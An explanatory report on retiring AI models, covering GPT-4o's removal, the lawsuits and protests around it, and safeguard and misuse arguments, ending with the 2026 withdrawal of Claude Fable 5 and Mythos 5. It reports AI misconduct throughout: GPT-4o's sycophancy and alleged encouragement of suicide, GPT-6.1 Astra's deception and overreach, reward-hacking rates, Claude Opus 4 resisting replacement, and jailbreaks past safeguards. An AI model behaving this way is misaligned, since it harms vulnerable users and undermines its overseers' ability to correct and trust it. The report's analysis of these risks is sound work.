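On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on February 13. According to TechBriefly (2026), Altman had promised after the August protests to give "plenty of notice" before any retirement. Users got fifteen days' notice. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT users thirty days' notice for GPT-4.5 and ninety for o3.

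The February date applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts. People who reached GPT-4o in other ways lost it at different times, and some still had it months later:

| Route | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT accounts | Lost it on August 7, 2025 |
| Paid ChatGPT accounts | Lost it in August 2025, regained it within days, lost it on February 13, 2026 |
| Custom GPTs in business and education workspaces | Kept it until April 3, 2026 |
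| API, `chatgpt-4o-latest` | Shut down on February 17, 2026 |
| API, May 2024 snapshot | Shutdown scheduled for October 23, 2026 |
| API, November 2024 snapshot | Still available in August 2026, with no shutdown date |

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. The April date comes from OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, which also explains that voice mode and image generation use models similar to GPT-4o and did not change. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* still listed GPT-4o among the models administrators could turn on, directly below an announcement that it was no longer available. The list was probably out of date.

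In its January notice, OpenAI said it was making no changes in the API "at this time", but it had already announced the most important one. In November it had given developers three months' notice that it would shut down `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API name for the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. In March 2025 OpenAI had said it planned to put that version's improvements into a dated snapshot, but by August 2026 it had not done so, as Wu points out. After February 17, developers could still buy GPT-4o, but only the 2024 versions.

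### Low usage or safety?

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed in August, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

With a reported 800 million weekly users, 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. The figure is also small partly because OpenAI limited GPT-4o to people paying at least $20 a month and made them select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. That is still a small minority, so low usage is a believable reason for retiring the model, especially as OpenAI retired three others in the same announcement.

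The Journal reported that OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings. They said they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer models. The newspaper cited unnamed people briefed on the decision. OpenAI's notice doesn't mention harm.

Several facts fit the Journal's account. GPT-4o had done much worse than GPT-5 on OpenAI's own sycophancy test. According to The Decoder, it is also particularly prone to sycophancy on another benchmark, Spiral-Bench. Altman had said publicly that the model was hurting some people. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor on OpenAI's well-being council, told the Journal that the model "kept a lot of people glued to it". In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had called it "an insufficiently aligned model" on X and hoped it would die soon, though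 that was one employee's opinion.

The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, and most involve GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than its rivals, because it was the default model in the most widely used chatbot for well over a year and would feature in most cases even if it were no worse. Showing that it was worse would require comparing the number of cases with the number of people using each model.

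OpenAI also had a reason to say little about safety. It announced the retirement one day before a California court held a hearing on whether to combine a group of lawsuits over GPT-4o. If the company had said it was retiring the model because it was dangerous, the plaintiffs could have quoted the statement. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that their suits pushed OpenAI to act, which may be true, but they have an interest in saying so.

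### The lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents filed the first of these suits, against OpenAI and Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that any harm came at least partly from his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. Allan Brooks, a surviving plaintiff and 48-year-old Canadian, says he had used ChatGPT as a resource for more than two years before it changed without warning and drew him into delusions.

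These first eight suits include five wrongful death claims, for people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs treat ChatGPT as a defective product and blame design features including flattery, a human-like manner, a memory that stored intimate details and a tendency to prolong conversations. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, lawyers for some of the plaintiffs describe the combined cases as arising from GPT-4o.

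On February 3, 2026, ten days before OpenAI removed the model, a San Francisco judge agreed to have one court handle twelve suits together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) paused them all until a judge was assigned to run them. The Journal counted thirteen, perhaps because the judge left out one case on the plaintiffs' list for lack of proof that the plaintiffs had given proper notice. OpenAI supported combining the suits. The Raine family opposed it, as did the bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Both the Adams and Soelberg estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions.

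Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed that case to continue alongside the one brought for Soelberg's mother, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg considered whether the two cases overlapped too much and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame for either death.

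*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) lists basic questions that courts still have to settle. One is whether product liability law covers ChatGPT, which OpenAI has described as a "software based service" rather than a product. In a similar case against Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product. Courts may also have to decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and whether the usual tests for a defective design can apply to a language model.

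Lawsuits against OpenAI continued after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Florida sued in June 2026. On October 13 and 14, the company faced thirteen more complaints, eight of them from state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, and they cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it was trying to make users dependent. Four of the five private suits will probably join the combined California cases.

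In one of those four suits, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that over about three months ChatGPT steered him from Stoic philosophy towards harmful ideas about life and death. He died on April 22, 2026, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), more than two months after ordinary users lost GPT-4o. If the allegations are true, they suggest that removing GPT-4o did not solve the wider problem and that newer models could also fail a vulnerable teenager.

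### What users said they were losing

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. He also credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He started crying when he heard about the retirement. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against it, including one that demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Some had romantic relationships with characters they had created with the model, which OpenAI removed the day before Valentine's Day.

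Other users had practical complaints. They had spent months learning how to prompt GPT-4o and had built their work around what it produced. One creative professional called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

Two studies have tried to measure people's motives for posting under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025, and two researchers read every post and labelled its themes. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it as a tool, and 6% did both. Most posts (59%) fit none of the study's categories.

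Lai also examined how people reacted to losing the choice of model. Among 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 52% made arguments about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. This suggests that some people objected to how OpenAI removed the model as well as to losing it, but 31 posts is a very small sample.

Wu studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. Wu sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4o. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

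Both studies are better evidence about the most committed protesters than about GPT-4o's users in general. Lai's study used posts from 381 accounts, and Wu's used posts from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. By comparison, hundreds of thousands of people may have been using the model every day.

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote fourteen conversations, each with ten messages from a distressed or lonely user. Each model went through every conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies in total, and an automated system scored each reply from 1 to 10.

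The three models' average empathy scores were almost identical, ranging from 8.73 for GPT-4o to 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis, scoring 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was more careful about giving advice that should come from a professional, scoring 9.70 to GPT-5-mini's 9.28. The models' overall safety scores did not differ significantly.

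These results support OpenAI's claim that newer models are safer in an emergency, though not in every respect. They are less useful for judging what users lost, because a scripted conversation of ten messages cannot reproduce months of shared history, and another language model did the scoring. A user who finds GPT-5 cold may be noticing its tone or rhythm, which could change without affecting an empathy score.

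### Can removing a model harm the people who depend on it?

Researchers had seen people grieve for chatbots before. Lai summarizes a 2024 study of people who used Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. They described the loss as deletion, departure or death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Users of a similar app, Replika, reported feeling grief and betrayal after it removed erotic role-play in 2023.

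People who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support might have been at greater risk. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who was attached to a character she had developed with it, warned the Journal that removing the model could lead to suicides. Nobody seems to have measured whether that happened. Lai and Wu studied only public posts, so they could see distress but not its medical consequences.

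Bringing a model back can also be dangerous, if one lawsuit's account is accurate. Austin Gordon, 40, had become deeply attached to GPT-4o, and he stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, he told it that he felt he had "lost something". It replied that it had "felt the break" too and that GPT-5 didn't love him the way it did. Gordon later killed himself, after GPT-4o had written what his family calls a "suicide lullaby", according to Harrison Dupré's *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*. His family claims that the restored model contributed to his death, though nobody can know whether he would have stayed away if OpenAI had not brought it back.

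OpenAI did more to prepare users for the second removal than for the first. The August reversal gave subscribers six more months with GPT-4o, and OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models. Staff discussed how to announce the retirement respectfully, and the company published a help document acknowledging that losing a familiar model could be hard for people who had relied on it in stressful moments. Users kept their old conversations, which would continue with a newer model.

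Wu found that protest posts peaked around the February removal, at a higher level than in August, despite the extra preparation. The preparation may still have helped, because the second removal was permanent and protesters had had six months to organize, both of which could have increased posting.

If GPT-4o was harming some of its users, a longer notice period would have exposed them to more of that harm. The users most at risk from the model may also have been the most at risk from losing it. OpenAI might have reduced both dangers by restoring GPT-4o in August 2025 only for people who already relied on it, which would have kept new users from becoming attached while giving existing ones time to adjust. Instead, it offered the model to anyone with a paid subscription.

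Lai recommends that companies plan for the end of a companion-like model, for example by letting users keep an archive, use the old model for a while, or carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. OpenAI did some of this. But it's not obvious that a company should help someone rebuild a relationship that is hurting them.

### Why the API stayed open

It is strange that OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to developers if the model was too dangerous for ChatGPT. OpenAI did not use the safety exception in its notice periods, which would have let it shut the model down quickly. It gave the standard three months' notice for `chatgpt-4o-latest` and six months' notice for the May 2024 snapshot, the version that the November lawsuits say it released too early. The snapshot was part of a batch that OpenAI said it was retiring for reliability and simplicity. Business customers also kept GPT-4o in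 their custom GPTs for seven weeks after everyone else in ChatGPT had lost it.

There is a reasonable safety argument for treating the API differently. Many of the alleged harms involve ChatGPT as a whole product, which remembers personal details and is available to anyone at any hour. A company that uses GPT-4o through the API to sort invoices exposes nobody to that risk. On this view, OpenAI removed the model from the product where it did the most damage and kept it in the API, where it was mostly harmless.

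This argument doesn't cover every use of the API, because developers can also build companion apps with it. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-4o through the API, so the poor crisis detection they found was in a version that developers could use. If OpenAI's main concern had been the model itself, it could have barred companion apps from using GPT-4o or set an early shutdown date for all of its snapshots.

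The evidence best fits a planned retirement in which safety was one of several reasons. OpenAI probably wanted to move vulnerable people away from GPT-4o, and low usage made that easier. But it did not treat the model as an emergency. It restored access under pressure in August 2025, and in 2026 it let business customers move off the model gradually.

The open API also gave users a way around the retirement. Some #keep4o posts discussed continuing with GPT-4o through the API, and shortly before the February removal, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that people were making their own replacements. This took effort, so probably few people did it, but they may have included some of the most attached users, whom OpenAI reportedly most wanted to move to a safer model.

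## Should older models with weaker safeguards be retired?

OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to developers after removing it from ChatGPT. Older models often stay on sale like this, so their weaker safeguards can stay in use long after the company has built better ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, 2026, became an example that August. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that a researcher found the model produced explicit content, which Anthropic's usage rules forbid, in ten out of ten direct requests. The researcher reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme for outsiders who find faults, and got only automated replies.

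Scott's article is a short news brief for product managers, so these details are second-hand. It also says that Opus 4.6 received about 1.17 million API requests on one day in August, and that customers could buy it through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as well.

Anthropic labels the model "Active (legacy)" and gives February 5, 2027, a year after its release, as the earliest retirement date. Retirement may come later, since Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, as active in early December 2026, after its earliest retirement date of October 15 had passed. Anthropic appears to base these dates on when a model was released, regardless of how strong its safeguards are.

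### The argument for retiring them

The case for early retirement combines three claims:

1. Developers protect their newer models better than their older ones.
2. Some older models are still capable enough to help with serious harm.
3. A person who wants that help will choose whichever capable model is easiest to misuse.

If all three are true, a developer can spend a year improving its safeguards and gain very little, because misusers will keep using last year's model. They also have many models to choose from. In early December 2026, Anthropic alone listed sixteen active models and two deprecated ones that it had not yet switched off.

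The argument can be written as a minimum. Suppose that a harmful task needs a model with at least ability *k*. Each available model *m* has an ability *c*(*m*), and getting past its safeguards takes an effort *e*(*m*). The effort the task requires is then

*E*(*k*) = the smallest *e*(*m*) among available models with *c*(*m*) ≥ *k*

Retiring a model raises *E*(*k*) only if that model was the easiest to misuse, and only up to the effort needed to misuse the next easiest. Better safeguards on any model other than the easiest leave *E*(*k*) unchanged.

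The case for retiring an older model depends heavily on the alternatives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task needs an ability of 65. An old hosted model has an ability of 70 and takes 1 hour to jailbreak. Its successor has an ability of 85 and takes 40 hours. An open-weight model takes 2 hours to retrain so that it stops refusing.

| Models available | Effort while the old model is on sale | Effort after its retirement |
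|---|---|---|
| Old and new hosted models | 1 hour | 40 hours |
| Both, plus an open-weight model with an ability of 60 | 1 hour | 40 hours |
| Both, plus an open-weight model with an ability of 75 | 1 hour | 2 hours |

In the first case, retiring the old model makes the task forty times harder. An open-weight model with an ability of 60 doesn't change this, because it can't do the task. But once an open-weight model reaches 75, retiring the old model adds only an hour. A harder task that needs an ability of 80 takes 40 hours in every case, so retiring the old model makes no difference.

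A rival company's poorly protected model has the same effect as the open-weight model in the last row. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard: Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

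If those results are right, Anthropic could have retired every old model it was selling in July 2026 and an attacker could still have paid under $300 for a capable one. FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard for all developers, consisting only of defenses that some of them already use. A common standard fits the problem because a company acting alone can raise *E*(*k*) only if it owns the weakest model.

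The claim that misusers seek out the model with the weakest safeguards is a guess about incentives, and it fits some misusers better than others. An organized group can compare models and buy access to several, but someone acting on impulse will probably use the app already on their phone. Impulsive misuse therefore depends on how many people use each model, so a popular old model could do more harm than an obscure one with worse safeguards. A cautious attacker may also avoid hosted models, even ones that are easy to misuse, because the developer can monitor accounts and report what it finds.

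### Are newer models better protected?

The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization that has tested more than 30 leading systems. Its specialists record how long they take to find universal jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, and finds that one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other to jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse. Computer Weekly describes a rise from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. A fortyfold increase would be, for example, from ten minutes to almost seven hours.

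This supports the claim that safeguards are improving, but it doesn't show that any particular old model is weaker than its successor, because AISI does not name the two systems and they may come from different companies. AISI found the improvement only in the best-protected models and only for some kinds of request. Opus 4.6's willingness to write explicit content is therefore weak evidence of how it handles questions about weapons, which developers usually guard more heavily. AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Safeguards that take an expert several hours to break would put off a casual misuser, but probably not a well-funded group.

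Developers' own tests also mostly favor newer models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did better than the company's other recent models on nearly every measure in an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's test. But these tests measure how a model behaves, and good behavior is only part of what stops a determined person from misusing it.

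Models released at about the same time can differ as much in their safeguards as models of different ages. The security company Gray Swan measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published reports, a day apart, on two new models. For chemical weapons, attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

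An attacker can try repeatedly, so the chance of at least one success is higher than either rate. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures. The tracker also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But a developer may notice the failed attempts and close the account.

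A model's age is a rough guide to the strength of its safeguards, and the company that made it is often a better one. Retiring models at a certain age would remove some well-protected models and leave some poorly protected new ones available. Testing each old model that is still available and acting on the results would be more sensible.

### Are older models still capable enough to matter?

Weak safeguards on an old model do no harm on tasks the model cannot do. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling at least about every eight months. Opus 5.5 came out about seven and a half months after Opus 4.6. At that pace, Opus 4.6 could complete cyber tasks only about half as long as those Opus 5.5 could.

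An older model doesn't become safe when better ones appear, because causing a given harm gets no harder. In biology, AISI first saw models write accurate instructions for laboratory experiments in late 2024, and later laboratory work showed that such instructions could be followed. In one AISI study, people without scientific training used leading models to plan a virus recovery experiment. Their odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Making a weapon takes much more than a written plan, but if models could give this kind of help by late 2024, then Opus 4.6, released more than a year later, very probably can too unless its safeguards stop it.

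Almost any language model is capable of producing explicit content, so retiring Opus 4.6 over what the researcher found would barely affect how much of it people could get from AI. People who wanted it would switch to a model with weaker safeguards. It might still be right for Anthropic to fix the problem to protect customers who build products for children or workplaces and rely on the model to follow the usage rules.

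The benefits of retiring a closed model last only until open-weight models match its capabilities. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, they would have matched Opus 4.6's cyber abilities between about June and September 2026. Opus 4.7, a better replacement, became available in April. If Anthropic had announced Opus 4.6's retirement that day with its usual sixty days' notice, customers would have lost access in mid-June. This would have kept those cyber abilities from misusers for between zero and just under three months. Retiring Opus 4.6 in February 2027, the earliest date Anthropic lists, will probably not keep them from misusers at all.

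This estimate is rough. It assumes Opus 4.6 was a leading model when it came out, and the gap may be longer in biology than in cybersecurity. A lone attacker may also find it hard to run a large open-weight model. Still, ordinary deprecation seems too slow to deal with a serious misuse risk. A developer that believes its old model has the weakest safeguards of any capable model on the market would need to restrict it within days or weeks, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o.

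### Adding safeguards to an old model

Instead of retiring an old model, a developer can often strengthen its safeguards by adding the newest classifier and applying current account monitoring to everyone who uses the model. In the formula, this raises *e*(*m*) without removing *m*, and customers keep the model they have tested.

FAR.AI's proposed standard is encouraging for older models because developers already run every defense it includes. A company that has built a classifier for its newest model has paid most of the development cost, although running it on an older model's traffic takes additional computing power. The company also needs to test the classifier on the older model's output, because that model may phrase a dangerous answer differently and a classifier trained on the newest model's replies could miss it.

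Anthropic defines a legacy model as one that "will no longer receive updates" and may be deprecated. It is unclear from this definition whether "updates" includes changes to the safeguards around the model as well as to its weights. If so, customers who stay on a legacy model are relying on protections that the company has stopped improving. Anthropic could settle the matter by promising to update the classifiers on every model for as long as the model is on sale.

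The case for retiring a model is stronger when the fault lies in how it talks to users, because a classifier is a poor remedy for such faults. A classifier can recognize requests for help making a weapon fairly well, because they contain specific technical details. It would have much more trouble detecting GPT-4o's habit of encouraging a lonely person over weeks of conversation, since each message might look harmless on its own.

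Another option is to close the old model to new users, as OpenAI did with `gpt-4-32k`. For a model with weak safeguards, this would let existing customers keep their access while preventing newcomers from signing up to exploit it. People could still reach the model through existing customers' products, so the developer would have to make those customers responsible for checking their own users.

### When the newer model is worse

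GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, was less safe in the company's tests than the model it was meant to improve on. It was more deceptive, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

This overreach was probably connected to OpenAI's success in reducing what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. A more persistent agent will get past more obstacles, including some that were deliberate limits. OpenAI's Saachi Jain described this kind of trade-off to the Wall Street Journal, and Rai quotes her as saying there is one "for anything regarding safety and alignment".

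A rule that the newest model must always replace the older one would have made OpenAI release a model that was more deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a similar case, except that OpenAI found the problem after release and had to restore the earlier version.

In both cases, the model's own conduct towards its users got worse. OpenAI didn't report that GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to jailbreak, so neither case directly contradicts the claim that newer models are harder to misuse. But a company deciding whether to retire an old model has to consider both misuse and the model's own conduct. The old model might be easier for a criminal to exploit, while its replacement is more likely to delete an ordinary customer's files in a mistaken attempt to help. A single ranking of models from weakest to strongest can't show both differences.

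OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the decline, and it seems to have made progress quickly. By mid-November, Gray Swan had tested GPT-6.2 Astra for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. The model cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model in the tracker, according to iAfrica. Reward hacking is related to dishonesty and exceeding instructions, the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1, but it is not the same, so the result is only indirect evidence that OpenAI fixed them.

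Other recent models did much worse on the same test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan. Customers would have good reason to complain if a developer retired an old model and recommended one that cheats half the time. Before setting a retirement date, a developer should at least run the replacement through every safety test the old model passed.

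### What retirement costs customers and researchers

A retired model stops working for everyone who built on it. Make, a service that businesses use to link programs and automate tasks, had to warn its customers before Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026. Any workflow that still used either model would fail after June 15, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. Customers had to find each affected step and choose another model, and some may have set up a workflow months earlier and forgotten which model it used.

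Switching to a newer model may take more than changing the model's name in a program. Anthropic says its models from version 4.7 onward reject non-default values for settings, such as "temperature", that control how random a model's answers are. It advises customers to guide the model through its prompt instead. Opus 4.6 is therefore the last Opus model that accepts non-default values. A company that set a low temperature to get consistent answers would have to rewrite its prompts and test them again.

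Newer models also give customers good reasons to switch voluntarily. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, and that Anthropic claims typical jobs cost about 40% less overall because the model also uses fewer tokens. So the customers who stay on an old model are probably those for whom switching is expensive, such as a company that must document every change to its software. A few may stay because the old model refuses fewer requests. The developer could look at who is left, and might find that most of the remaining risk comes from a small number of accounts.

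Sixty days' notice gives customers time to test a replacement, but misusers also learn how long they have left. Anthropic has kept close to its promised minimum. On November 23, 2026, it announced that it would retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, exactly 60 days later. It gave 60 to 62 days' notice for the other models it deprecated between February and September 2026, apart from Mythos Preview, which has no retirement date yet. Shorter notice would make sense for a model that is dangerous in skilled hands, but much less sense for one that writes explicit content.

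Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model ends researchers' access to it for ongoing and comparative studies, and a newer model cannot replace it in that work. To find out whether newer models are better protected, researchers have to test old and new ones with the same methods. They cannot rely on last year's results, because those tests did not include jailbreaks invented this year. Keeman and Keeman could check whether GPT-4o was more empathetic than its successors only because OpenAI still sold it through the API. A developer could preserve most of a model's research value by ending general sale but keeping the model available to approved researchers, who are few enough to monitor closely.

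Retiring a model can also hurt ordinary users, as the protests over GPT-4o showed, though few people are likely to be as attached to a model they use through another company's software.

### Concerns about the models themselves

Anthropic lists two further downsides of retirement, risks to safety and to the models' welfare. It bases the safety concern on its own tests, reporting in its 2025 commitments on preserving models that some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but used less ethical ones when the scenario left it no other option.

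It's hard to know how much weight to give these tests, because the researchers built scenarios with very few options, and a model may respond to a fictional plot much as it would continue a story. But companies now give models access to email, code and payment systems, so a model that resisted replacement even occasionally could do real damage. This concern affects how to retire an old model more than whether to retire it. A hurried withdrawal, in which the model is still working on tasks and can read about its own removal, resembles the test scenarios more closely than a planned one does.

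Anthropic has responded by trying to make retirement less final. It keeps the weights of its publicly released models and interviews a model before retiring it to learn the model's view of its retirement. Claude Opus 3 was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic had also said it might keep some older models available for longer and, where possible, honor preferences that models express in these interviews. It has tried both with Opus 3, which many users and researchers find especially compelling and which people can still use after its official retirement.

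It is unclear whether models have any welfare to protect, but Anthropic's measures cost little, which makes them easier to justify. They also conflict little with the case for retiring weakly protected models. Misusers can't send requests to stored weights, so storing a model prevents its misuse as effectively as deleting it would, unless somebody steals the file.

The conflict arises if Anthropic brings old models back. Opus 3 is probably safe to start with. It dates from early 2024, before AISI saw any model write accurate laboratory instructions, and many open-weight models have since overtaken it. A model like Opus 4.6 is riskier while few open-weight models can match it, but the risk falls as they catch up. Anthropic could reduce the remaining risk by running its current classifiers with a returning model, although these would also block some of the answers that made people want the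 model back.

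## The US government order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026)

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. In the earlier cases, the developer chose to withdraw the model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers use to break in) than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The company therefore offered it only to a small number of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards. Its classifiers blocked many cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards kept ordinary subscribers from using Mythos's hacking abilities,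 so a way around them was potentially serious.

### Release, order and return

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government about the date several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

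On Friday the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called a meeting of senior White House officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Anthropic's source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic kept the models up until the formal order came that evening. The programmer Simon Willison had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and at 9:59 p.m. Eastern it received an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

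The government then relaxed the order in two steps:

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to trusted partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Approved for listed organizations |
| June 30 | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| July 1 | Back worldwide | Back, for trusted partners only |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed both June letters. In the second, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own platforms and soon afterwards on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

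### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The order required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world, or face criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. It didn't mention Americans. Under export rules, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the order covered, for example, a German student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

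Anthropic already barred people in China from using its products, but blocking access by country couldn't enforce a rule about nationality, and the company had no quick way to check users' nationality.

Business customers made the problem harder because their software usually sends requests under the company's own account, so Anthropic can't tell which employee is behind each one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in a client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that these customers might have compliance duties of their own if a foreign employee's request reached the models indirectly, for example through a sales tool or an automated agent.

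Anthropic might have kept serving a short list of verified American users, but even a list of American hospitals or banks would have risked breaking the order, because almost any large organization employs some foreigners. The June 26 letter removed this risk for Mythos 5 by exempting the listed organizations and their foreign staff, which only the government could do.

### The legal power

A June 2 executive order had asked AI companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the order was voluntary and gave officials no way to stop a release. Officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn within hours had to use an existing power, and they chose export control.

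The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs those controls. It normally publishes rules that list what companies may not send abroad without a license. It can also confidentially notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now requires a license. Lutnick used such a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on a regulation against exports that risk helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

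Lawyers objected that the military intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country. They also said that controlled "technology" usually means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one.

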